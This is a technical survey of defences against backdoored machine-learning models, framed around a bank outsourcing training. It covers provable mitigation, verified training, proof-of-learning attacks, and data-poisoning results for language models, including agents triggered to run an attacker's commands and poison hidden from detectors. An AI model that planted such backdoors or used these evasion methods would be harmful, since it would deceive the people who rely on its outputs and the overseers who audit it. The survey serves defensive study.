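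Snoogle can still choose any answer within the $1,000 margin, which matters to an applicant near a cut-off. Random rounding reduces this influence. If the bank accepts errors of up to $11,000, rounding lets Snoogle change the probability of any outcome by at most about ten percentage points.

The third row of the table describes a mitigator that uses labelled examples to measure the bias in the model's answers and subtract it, so Snoogle can't push the average answer up or down. This mitigator also magnifies errors less, but that improvement is only theoretical for now, because with the proof's constants the bound on the failure probability stays above 100% until s exceeds about 2 × 10^17.

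For polynomials, the error grows so fast that the theorem is hard to use. With 100 inputs and degree 2, the model has to be about four billion times more accurate than the recovered answers. With 1,000 inputs and degree 3, a polynomial has about 168 million coefficients, so training from scratch would take a lot of data and computation, while the mitigator needs only four queries per round. But the model would have to be more than 10^18 times as accurate as the recovered answers, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. The theorems work best for linear formulas, but a linear formula with 100 inputs has only 101 coefficients, so a bank could probably fit it from a few hundred past applications without Snoogle.

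### What no mitigator can do

Some of this error growth is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two polynomials on a ball of radius 1. One is zero everywhere, and the other is

(1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2)

which equals 1 at the centre. With 100 inputs and d = 4, the two differ by less than 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball, because nearly all of its volume is close to the surface. If Snoogle's model answers 0 everywhere, a mitigator that can only query the model can't tell which polynomial is the truth. The argument applies to mitigators that must recover the true value at every input, a stricter goal than the paper's definition of security. The polynomial mitigator meets this stricter goal, so its error has to grow at least like some power of n proportional to d.

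Mitigation also needs its assumption about how the data is distributed. If Snoogle is honest and the model answers every question correctly, the mitigator is a learner that can ask for the label of any input. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that this ability hardly helps if the inputs may follow any distribution, so a mitigator that worked for all distributions would be no faster than training a new model.

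The same holds if the correct labels have no pattern, as when a coin toss decides each one, because knowing the label of one input then doesn't help predict any other. Both arguments concern mitigators that only query the model, but reading the weights might help in some cases.

### Photographs and sentences

Nobody has shown that photographs or text have the structure these theorems need. Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

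To use the trick on a photograph, the bank would have to replace "is this a stop sign?" with several questions, each about a picture that looks like a random draw from all ordinary pictures, and then combine the answers. Averaging two photographs gives a blurred double image, and the bank can infer little about the model's answers on such images from its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Paraphrasing a sentence gives ordinary text but keeps the topic, so a backdoor triggered by a topic would be triggered by every version.

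Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest looking for broader families of problems, or using the model's weights as well as its answers. Choudhary and colleagues, who hid a sparse direction in image classifiers, also conclude that future work should prioritise defences that neutralise backdoors without first finding them.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes another approach, recent work by a different group on "testable sanitization", which assumes nothing about the distribution of the data. The user supplies a model that is meant to have few inputs close to its decision boundary, and the algorithm either rejects it or returns a similar model that does have few such inputs. But the distance over which the answers are protected shrinks by a factor of about √n, which is 100 for a model with 10,000 input features.

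Someone still has to train a model with this property. Lange and colleagues propose an algorithm that does so when the inputs follow a normal distribution. It finds a robust classifier that is almost as accurate as the best robust one. Its running time is at best about n^(K²/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K limits how many inputs lie near the boundary and ε is the extra error allowed. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about n^100 steps, so the algorithm shows that such training is possible but is not yet practical.

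A local mitigator works after seeing the query, and some evidence suggests that this may give it an advantage over any fixed model. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defender who does extra computation for each question can withstand attackers who defeat every published model that is trained on the same budget and takes little compute to run. The result relies on this artificial task and several cryptographic assumptions, and the attackers look for difficult inputs rather than planting backdoors.

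### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a narrower problem, in which the defender has one particular input and must decide whether it triggers a backdoor. They describe it as a game about a class of functions F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F.
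2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer at x* but agree with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's complete description and has to say which case it is.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose every function in F answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, they could let f answer 1 at x* and f* answer 1 at another random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that answers 1 at a single random input, and an unrelated input on which it answers 0. The defender could only guess, even though the class is very simple.

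If computing time is unlimited, defence is about as hard as learning. The VC dimension measures this difficulty. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of labels. The defender can almost always win if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender draws a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer for the input it has been given. It repeats this with new samples and flags the input if the vote among the predictions disagrees with the function. The samples have to be small enough that most of them contain no corrupted input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. A rare trigger is hard to find by testing but easier to recognise when it arrives,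 because the function's answers on other inputs can still be used to predict the correct one.

This method can take exponential time. With an efficient defender, three results apply:

- **If an efficient algorithm can learn F from random examples, an efficient defender exists.** It uses the same voting method.
- **Defence can be easier than learning.** Suppose each function in F looks random but may make an exception for one input, which its description lists. Nobody can learn such a function from examples, but the defender only has to check whether the input in hand is the exception. Christiano and colleagues prove that such classes exist in an idealised model where all programs share a huge random table, and conjecture that they exist for ordinary programs too.
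- **Defence is impossible if F contains all programs of moderate size.** This assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

For the impossibility result, f is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. To build f*, the attacker uses a punctured version of the key, which gives the right bit everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the bit there. The attacker then adds a rule that returns the wrong bit at x* and obfuscates the program. Both bits look equally plausible at x*, and the obfuscation hides the rule, so no efficient defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Someone with the original key could spot the trigger at once.

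Decision trees are a more natural example of models that are easy to defend. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are evenly distributed, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−40. If x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and depth b in f*, at least a share 2^−(a+b) of all inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them. That share can be at most ε, so a + b is at least 40. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more in f with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. If x* does not, b is more than 20, so a defender who rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more in the tree they are given is almost always right.

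Christiano and colleagues find this kind of defence more promising than one that relies on learning, because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate in training but misbehaves on inputs that are rare in training. If ordinary learning produced that behaviour, a defence that relies on learning might reproduce it.

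### Which assumptions fit the bank

The two theories make nearly opposite assumptions.

| | Secure mitigation | Defendability game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs | nature | the attacker |
| Who chooses the input in question | the attacker | chance |
| Access to the model | queries only | full description |
| True labels | may contain noise | follow a function in F exactly |
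| Labelled examples | some methods use real ones | only the suspect model's own answers |
| The defender's task | give an answer the attacker can't influence | decide whether the attacker changed the answer |

Secure mitigation fits the bank's situation better than the defendability game, because Snoogle doesn't decide who applies for loans but its customers do decide what to write on the form. In the defendability game, the trigger is an ordinary input drawn at random. A cleaned profile has been altered, so a defence that wins the game might still miss it. The impossibility result carries over to secure mitigation, since an attacker who can also choose the trigger is at least as strong.

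This result doesn't carry over to data poisoners, because the attacker in the game writes the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) draws this distinction and proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule behind a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples. The defender does this by repeating the attacker's training, which requires the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution.

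## Proving that training was honest

The defences so far are used after Snoogle delivers a model. The bank could instead make Snoogle prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Most of the tampering in earlier sections would make such a proof fail, so the bank wouldn't have to search the model for the effects of that tampering.

### What a proof of training shows

The proof is a short file that Snoogle delivers with the weights. Making one takes six steps:

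1. The bank and Snoogle write down the algorithm, including the architecture, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps.
2. Snoogle publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint that Snoogle can't later match to different numbers. If the bank supplied the records, it can compute their fingerprint itself.
3. Snoogle trains the model and keeps the intermediate results.
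4. It writes the whole run as equations in whole-number arithmetic modulo a large prime. Matrix products become long sums. Functions such as eˣ don't reduce to adding and multiplying, so a public table lists the valid pairs of input and output, and Snoogle proves that every pair it used is in the table.
5. It proves that its numbers satisfy the equations, and that each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.
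6. The bank checks the proof, and checks that the delivered weights match the final commitment.

The long sums in step 5 need sumcheck, a method that exposes a false total with a few random questions. Suppose Snoogle claims that f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, added up over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, comes to 10 modulo 101. The true total is 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. The bank asks for the sum over y alone, with x left open. The correct answer is 7x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To match its claimed total of 10, Snoogle has to send a different formula, such as 8x + 1. The bank then picks a random x, say 10, and asks Snoogle to justify 81, when the true value is 71. Snoogle is still defending a false claim, now about a sum with one fewer variable. After the next round no variables are left, and the bank compares Snoogle's last answer with f at a single random point.

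Snoogle gets away with this at most 2 times in 101. Real systems use primes of around 2^254, which makes the chance negligible. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The bank doesn't have to be present, because Snoogle can derive each "random" question by hashing everything it has sent so far.

If an attacker added a hidden second loss, a term that trains against a detector, or a signature check beside the network, the computation would change and the proof's equations would no longer hold. This guarantee depends on hardness assumptions, as the undetectable backdoors do.

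### Why the random numbers need a certificate

The white-box backdoors of 2022 would pass this proof because they change only the random numbers used in training, and testing the weights wouldn't reveal the change. The bank therefore needs evidence of where those numbers came from, and Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to get it.

The bank can supply the random numbers itself, probably by sending a short seed. The proof would then also cover the generator that turns the seed into starting weights and a batch order. If Snoogle knows the seed while it can still change the data or the code, it can tailor them to the seed, so the bank should send the seed only after both are fixed.

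Alternatively, Snoogle can prove that it sampled the numbers correctly. But a proof that the weights came from the agreed generator and *some* seed doesn't show that Snoogle used the first seed it tried. With a million attempts, it could get a property that turns up by chance once in a million. Retrying seeds would not work for the random-features backdoor, because at the loosest setting Collins and colleagues tested, honest weights for 1,200 features fit a given key with probability about 10^−839. It might be enough for a more modest goal, such as a batch order that favours one group of applicants.

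The third way is for several servers to flip coins together. Each one commits to a random string, then all of them open their commitments and add the strings bit by bit without carrying. From 0110, 1010 and 0111 they get 1011. If even one server chose its string at random, the result is random. The last server to open can see the result before anyone else and refuse to continue. The servers need a rule for refusals, because if a refusal led to a new draw, a dishonest server could keep refusing until it liked the result.

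Any of the three would also stop the 2026 backdoor for deep networks, because Snoogle could no longer build the first layer around a list it knows.

Not all existing systems include this step. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the arithmetic of fine-tuning but takes the random starting values and the choice of batches as given, so Snoogle could pick both. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler whose choice of batches an outsider can verify.

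### Training on data the trainer never sees

With a proof alone, the bank still has to give Snoogle its customers' records. Alam and Saalmann describe an alternative, secure two-party computation, in which the bank and Snoogle train the model together and Snoogle learns nothing about the data.

One common way to do this is to split every number into two random-looking shares. An income of 52, modulo 101, might become 30 for the bank and 22 for Snoogle. To add two incomes, each side adds its own shares. To multiply them, the two sides must also exchange messages. The version secure against cheating detects any departure from the agreed steps. The two sides can also draw the random numbers jointly, as in the coin-flipping protocol.

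The drawback of a share-based design is that the bank has to compute on its shares throughout training, even though it went to Snoogle because it lacked computers. Alam and Saalmann say that both approaches still need practical work because models are so large.

### How large a model anyone has proved

How large a network can be proved to have been trained honestly depends on what counts as training. When every weight changes, the published systems stop at around ten million parameters. *zkDL* (2023) and the Kaizen system, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), each prove a batch update for a network of that size. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) reached 12 million with a recurrent network that models text.

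Liao and colleagues handled models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they trained only an adapter, and each step they proved used one example. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also handles 13 billion parameters.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | a full training step | 10 million | under 1 s per step | not given |
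| Kaizen, as listed by Liang and colleagues | full training | 10 million | 882 s per step | 0.13 s |
| Li and Fan | full training | 12 million | 70 s per step | 0.02 s |
| Liao and colleagues | an adapter training step | 13 billion | 249 s per step | 3.7 s |
| Liang and colleagues | the finished model's score | 13 billion | 131 s, once | under 0.5 s |

The times aren't directly comparable because the hardware and tasks differ. The last row is a proof of the finished model's test performance, not of its training, despite the paper's title. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. This order stops the trainer from tuning the model to the test, but a backdoored model's good score would still be real.

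*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a training step for adapters takes about a thousand times as long as computing it. A step that takes a quarter of a second takes over four minutes to prove, not counting up to nine minutes for the commitments. A run of 10,000 such steps would take about 40 minutes to compute and 29 days to prove on one GPU. Checking the proof of one step takes 3.7 seconds, and a bank with the data and a similar GPU could redo the step many times in that time. Separate proofs for each step therefore make sense mainly when the data or weights have to stay secret. Combining them into one short proof for the whole run, as Li and Fan do, makes checking quick.

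Xia and colleagues, who share an author with the adapter paper, later remeasured the same system. Checking took 14% to 31% of the proving time, far more than the original figures imply. One step with a 13-billion-parameter model on a long input took 327 seconds and didn't fit on a GPU with 40 GB of memory.

These systems also replace the GPU's floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one a GPU normally performs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to avoid both this mismatch and the computation needed to prove a whole training run. The trainer would run the usual floating-point computation and publish fingerprints of each layer's inputs and outputs along the way. An auditor would later pick random steps and random entries, and the trainer would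 prove only those. Recording devices on the network cables would make it harder to fake a run.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has measured the overhead of the whole system, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. It calls proving the backward pass for a million-parameter model the riskiest of these, and says nobody has done it. Given the systems in the table, that last claim can only be true of the floating-point version.

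Random sampling works better for their purpose, enforcing limits on computing power, than for the bank's. With 4,605 sampled entries, the auditor catches a deviation that affects 1% of a result almost every time. If the deviation affects only 0.01%, the chance of catching it falls to 37%. The auditor also has to pick a step where the tampering happened, and a backdoor may require tampering with only a few steps.

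### Checkpoint logs

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) gave up on cryptographic guarantees to get something that scales. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, together with a record of which examples it used. A verifier loads one saved checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps and accepts if

d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) < δ

where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the logged one and d is a distance. The tolerance δ is there because GPUs don't give exactly the same result twice. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that faked logs contain unusually large jumps.

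Researchers broke this scheme within months. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the attacker starts from a finished model that someone else trained and invents a series of checkpoints leading up to it, with every gap smaller than δ. The attacker also alters the training data slightly so that the verifier's own updates are tiny too.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack works only when k is large, and the verifier can choose a smaller k. Their own attacks work across settings and need less computation. One exploits the fact that the verifier repeats only the largest updates, so the attacker includes a few large, genuine updates and fakes the rest. Scaling the tolerance to the size of each update defeated every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues still concluded that nobody can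 build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep networks train.

The scheme is mainly meant to catch someone who claims credit for training without doing the work. Snoogle, by contrast, would do all the work but tamper with a little of it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports a verifier that repeats 50 of 1,000 epochs, using 6.1% as much computation as training. If Snoogle tampered with only one epoch, chosen at random, it would escape detection 95% of the time.

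Repeating every segment wouldn't prove that training was honest either. Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.1 and Snoogle nudges the weights by 0.05 in the same direction in each of 1,000 segments. Every segment passes, and the nudges add up to 50 unless honest training pulls the weights back. Random hardware noise of the same size would add up to only about 1.6.

Making training repeat exactly removes the noise, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for doing this on eight GPUs. The bank could then hire two rival firms, give both the same seed and compare their checkpoints. If the final weights differ, about ten comparisons are enough to find which of 1,000 segments was the first to differ, and a referee repeats that segment to see which firm cheated. This works as long as one of the two firms is honest. It doubles the price of training, whereas a proof might multiply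 it by a thousand, so it looks like the best value at present for a bank that has an agreed algorithm and doesn't mind showing its data to both firms.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change, then sign a statement of which program ran. Snoogle could train inside one and send the bank the signed statement. The protected program could also draw the random numbers, which would give a version of the second remedy that takes little computation.

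This is fast because the chip does ordinary arithmetic. But Xia and colleagues point out that the bank has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area, without the mathematical assurance of a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a handful of companies control the designs, which complicates agreements between countries, and that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to deploy. A bank that already trusts its chip supplier may find these limits acceptable.

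### What verified training still lets through

A proof with certified randomness removes nearly every advantage a malicious trainer has over a data poisoner, but it doesn't prevent data poisoning. If someone has poisoned the bank's records, Snoogle will train on them faithfully and prove that it did. Secure two-party training has the same gap. Alam and Saalmann explain that such protocols force a cheating party to follow the agreed steps but can't stop it from supplying false inputs. The commitment does give the bank a fixed record of the training set, which would help it trace the cause if it ever noticed a problem.

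The agreed code can also be malicious. If the specification includes a library with a hidden second loss, the proof will confirm that training followed the specification, including that loss.

Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious problem than cost, which is that a bank hiring Snoogle for its expertise, and not just its computers, has no agreed algorithm to check the training against. Snoogle designs the network and writes the training procedure, so it could include a backdoor in either and still prove that it followed its own instructions. The bank could ask reviewers to approve the design first, but reviewers in the human tests described earlier often missed backdoors in a model's definition.

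Expertise also involves a lot of trial and error. If Snoogle tries 100 designs and delivers the best, a proof of the winning run doesn't show how Snoogle chose it. The bank could make the search part of the agreed algorithm, but then Snoogle would have to prove all 100 runs.

Keeping the design secret makes this worse. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose protecting the trainer's trade secrets by showing the auditor only a fingerprint of the architecture. That is reasonable for checking how much computing power a company used, but the bank would have to accept a proof about a network whose definition it isn't allowed to read. Goldwasser and colleagues did not cover the case where the client is buying expertise, leaving it to future work.

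## What a data poisoner can and cannot reproduce

A proof of honest training doesn't stop data poisoning, so the bank's remaining risk depends on which of the malicious trainer's results an attacker can reproduce just by adding or changing training examples.

### The least access each attack needs

Some of the attacks need much less access than a malicious trainer has. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe the signature backdoor as a change to the finished model, and Choudhary and colleagues also plant their sparse direction in a finished model, so the training can be entirely honest. A website that hosts models, or an employee who copies the files, could carry out either attack. Anyone can publish a model without restriction on Hugging Face, a public repository of models.

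An attacker can plant the random-features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues by controlling only the random numbers used in training. In principle, someone who had tampered with the bank's random number generator could plant it in a model that the bank trained itself.

| Attack | Least access needed | What the attacker gets | Best substitute using only data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden second loss | the code that computes the loss | a working trigger and near-normal accuracy | poisoned examples, which achieve the same |
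| Chosen batches | the choice and order of examples | a trigger learned from genuine examples | poisoned examples, which an audit of the data might find |
| Training against a detector | the loss and a copy of the detector | a pass from that detector | adaptive poisoning, against some detectors |
| Backdoor in the architecture | the model's definition | a trigger that survives retraining on new data | poisoned examples, if the user retrains on them again |
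| Leak between users | the model's definition | other users' answers or questions | none |
| Signature check | the finished model | black-box undetectable and non-replicable | a secret prompt that anyone who sees it can copy |
| Obfuscated signature check | the finished model, and a customer who accepts obfuscation | white-box undetectable and non-replicable | none known |
| Random features with Gaussian pancakes | the random numbers | white-box undetectable | none known |
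| Sparse direction in a trained classifier | the finished weights | hard to tell from the original plus noise | a strong direction without the noise that hides it |
| First layer that nearly erases a secret list | the first layer's random numbers | statistically close to an honest network | none known |

The entry for leaks between users is more certain than the others, because no setting of the weights can cause such leaks in an ordinary network.

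### How many poisoned documents a working trigger takes

A data poisoner can easily get a working trigger and normal accuracy, as BadNets showed for images. For language models, researchers used to assume the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to backdoor a model trained on 260 billion.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained a piece of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The team also varied the amount of clean text for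 the smaller models, and trained three models for each setting, 72 in total.

The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as visible gibberish, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

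The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Attack success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused such requests, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and the team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command.

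Hu and colleagues first poisoned 0.1% of the training text, about 500,000 documents. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary string that users' requests might contain, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker has to slip into the agent's input. These figures overstate how often a single attempt works, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They didn't test the ordinary string with that few documents.

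250 poisoned documents may be enough for simple behaviours, but a backdoor that has to survive several more stages of training can take far more. Larger models were also easier to attack. With the ordinary string, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poison did not noticeably reduce ability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for models without poison.

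An outsider also has to get the documents into the training set, whereas a malicious trainer can simply add them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that text added to a web page through a comment form has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final corpus. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would require comments on about 190,000 pages. To allow for a lower chance, they give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

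### Hiding poisoned examples inside the network

Tan and Shokri evaded spectral signatures and activation clustering by adding a second network's loss to the training objective. A data poisoner can't add a loss, but can add examples that have a similar effect. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this adaptive poisoning in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*.

The first is a set of examples that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. At the bank, the attacker would mark some applications ending in 13 as "approve" and leave others ending in 13 with the correct decision. The ending alone then no longer determines the label, so the network has to combine it with the rest of the application. This makes the poisoned examples less likely to form a separate group in the network's representations.

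These extra examples also weaken the backdoor. The second component compensates by using weak or partial versions of the trigger in the training data, varied from one example to the next. To use the backdoor, the attacker submits the full trigger, which produces a stronger response than any training example did.

Adaptive poisoning targets the assumption that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the network's internal representations. It does not specifically counter detectors that examine the weights. Choudhary and colleagues note that poisoning affects a model only indirectly, and that recent work still finds separable traces of poisoning in the representations.

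### Moving the weights with data

A malicious trainer can set the weights to any values. Researchers have studied how close poisoned data can come to this level of control by comparing poisoning with gradient attacks, in which the attacker sends false gradients. Gradient attacks are possible in federated learning, where users keep their data on their own devices and a central server combines the updates they compute.

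Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one setting the two attacks are equally powerful. Each user n has a model θₙ fitted to their own data Dₙ, and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

where the first sum measures how badly each user's model fits that user's data, and the second penalises differences from the global model. The theorem states that an attacker can steer ρ to a target by sending gradients that settle down over time if and only if some data set would bring ρ as close to the target as the attacker likes.

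The attacker works out which personal model would pull the global model to the target, then submits enough data labelled by that personal model for the algorithm to learn it. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance, each model is a single weight, and nine honest users have so much data that their weights stay at 1. The global weight is then the average of all ten users' weights. To bring the global weight to 0, the attacker needs a personal weight of −9, and gets it by submitting examples that follow y = −9x.

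The theorem has several conditions:

- The losses are convex, which roughly means that they have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in.
- The algorithm recovers any user's preferred model if that user supplies enough honest data.
- The learning rate is constant, and the penalty has one of a few standard forms.
- The attacker may need a lot of data and computation, since the theorem doesn't limit either.

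Farhadkhani and colleagues show that federated linear regression and classification meet the learning condition. The attacker's influence depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty is the distance instead of its square, every user pulls on the global weight with the same force, however far away they are, so in the example the weight settles at the median, 1. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a smooth version of this penalty prevents attackers from moving the model arbitrarily.

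The losses of deep networks aren't convex. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tried to imitate gradient attacks on image classifiers. They computed a harmful gradient, then searched for images that produce a similar one. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than a typical network has weights, so most gradients can't be reproduced this way.

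When poisoned images made up 1% of each batch and the network trained with plain gradient descent, three of four runs broke down completely. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update, even 20% poison lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%. Sending the harmful gradients directly had reduced it to 10%, the same as guessing, when they made up just 1% of each batch.

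The attacker in these experiments knows the network's weights at every step and adds new images to every batch, which an ordinary data poisoner can't do. The attacker also aims to wreck the model, not to plant a backdoor. The experiments therefore compare what an attacker can do to a network with images and with gradients, and are weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

### Subliminal learning

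Data can also pass on a trait that nobody can see in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model came to prefer owls too after it was trained on those lists. The effect did not appear when the two models had started from different base models.

The shared start matters because it keeps a small training step from moving the student away from the teacher, the model that writes the data. Let a be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the common starting weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about J·a, where J lists how fast the output changes with each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one small step to copy that output moves by η·Jᵀ·J·a. The inner product of this step with a is η·‖J·a‖²,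 which is never negative, whatever the input is about.

Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a = (0.1, 0.3), and the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is J = (1, 2). The teacher's output is then higher than the student's by J·a = 0.7. At a learning rate of 0.1, one training step moves the student's weights by (0.07, 0.14), which reduces their distance from the teacher's from 0.32 to 0.16. If the student and teacher had started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would no longer be J·a, and the argument would fail.

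This could help a poisoner when the bank fine-tunes a public model. The attacker could plant a backdoor in another copy of that model, have that copy write harmless-looking text, and contribute the text to the bank's training data. But the calculation covers only small steps, and the owl experiment passed on a general preference with no trigger. The poisoner would also have no proof that the change is undetectable, and the results don't cover a network that the bank trains from its own random weights.

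### A secret prompt that never appears in the data

A backdoor key is secret, but a poisoned data set normally contains the trigger, where anyone can find it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to poison data without exposing the trigger. Its purpose is to help data owners show that someone trained a model on their text.

The owner picks a random prompt of 256 tokens and a random response, and computes the gradient that would teach a model to give that response to that prompt. The owner then searches for other texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction and adds those texts, but not the secret prompt or response, to the data.

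Models learned the secret with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. The researchers checked whether each secret token was among the model's 20 most likely choices. An unpoisoned model has a 20 in 49,136 chance of this, or about 0.04% per token. The probability of matching the 1.4-billion-parameter model's result by luck was about 10^−55.

That figure limits the risk of accusing an innocent model, but it doesn't show that the poison is hard to find. The poisoned texts look like nonsense, and a standard text-quality filter rejected all of them. The owner also has to know the victim's tokenizer. The design assumes knowledge of the architecture too, although poison made with one size of model worked on others.

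The secret is also weaker than a backdoor key. It is one prompt with one response, and the experiments didn't show that it can turn an arbitrary input into a triggered one. Anyone who sees the prompt once can reuse it.

### A theorem that separates the two attackers

In October 2026, Kaneko proved that some backdoors a malicious trainer can plant cannot be planted through the labels of poisoned examples. The theorem is about the trigger rule V, which returns 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for all others. Some rules are hard to learn, meaning no efficient algorithm can work them out from labelled examples.

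The proof treats the attack itself as a learning algorithm. Let S be a set of inputs labelled by V, let Train be the training procedure, and let B check whether a model gives the attacker's chosen output on an input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

takes labelled examples and returns a copy of the rule. If the backdoored model misses 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 2% of the others, h makes exactly those errors. This is why a defender can reconstruct the rule by repeating the attacker's training. It also means that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient training procedure can install it from labels. A malicious trainer can avoid this limit by writing the rule into the weights.

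Making the rule depend on a secret number doesn't help the poisoner. If the user has to supply the number with each input, the defender can read it. Otherwise, the number can affect the weights only through the labels, so the theorem applies.

Kaneko's title, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, omits two of the theorem's conditions. First, the defender needs labelled examples that include triggered ones. The bank might have some after discovering a fraud but none before, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to detect a backdoor. Second, the attacker's examples have to come from the same distribution as the inputs that later test the backdoor. This excludes examples optimised to match a secret, as in *Winter Soldier*.

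Kaneko also tested how many examples a defender needs in practice, using backdoors that fire only when all of k secret strings appear in the text. The number of examples increased about threefold at each step, and the defender needed either the same number as the attacker or one step more. That is a looser match than the paper's description, "essentially the cost at which the attacker installs it".

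In another version, the defender started without any triggered examples and used a trigger search to find likely ones. This made no difference with one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about one extra step, and with ten, the defender mostly failed within 10,000 examples. Finding triggered inputs can therefore be hard even when rebuilding the rule from them is easy.

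### Could honest training learn a signature check?

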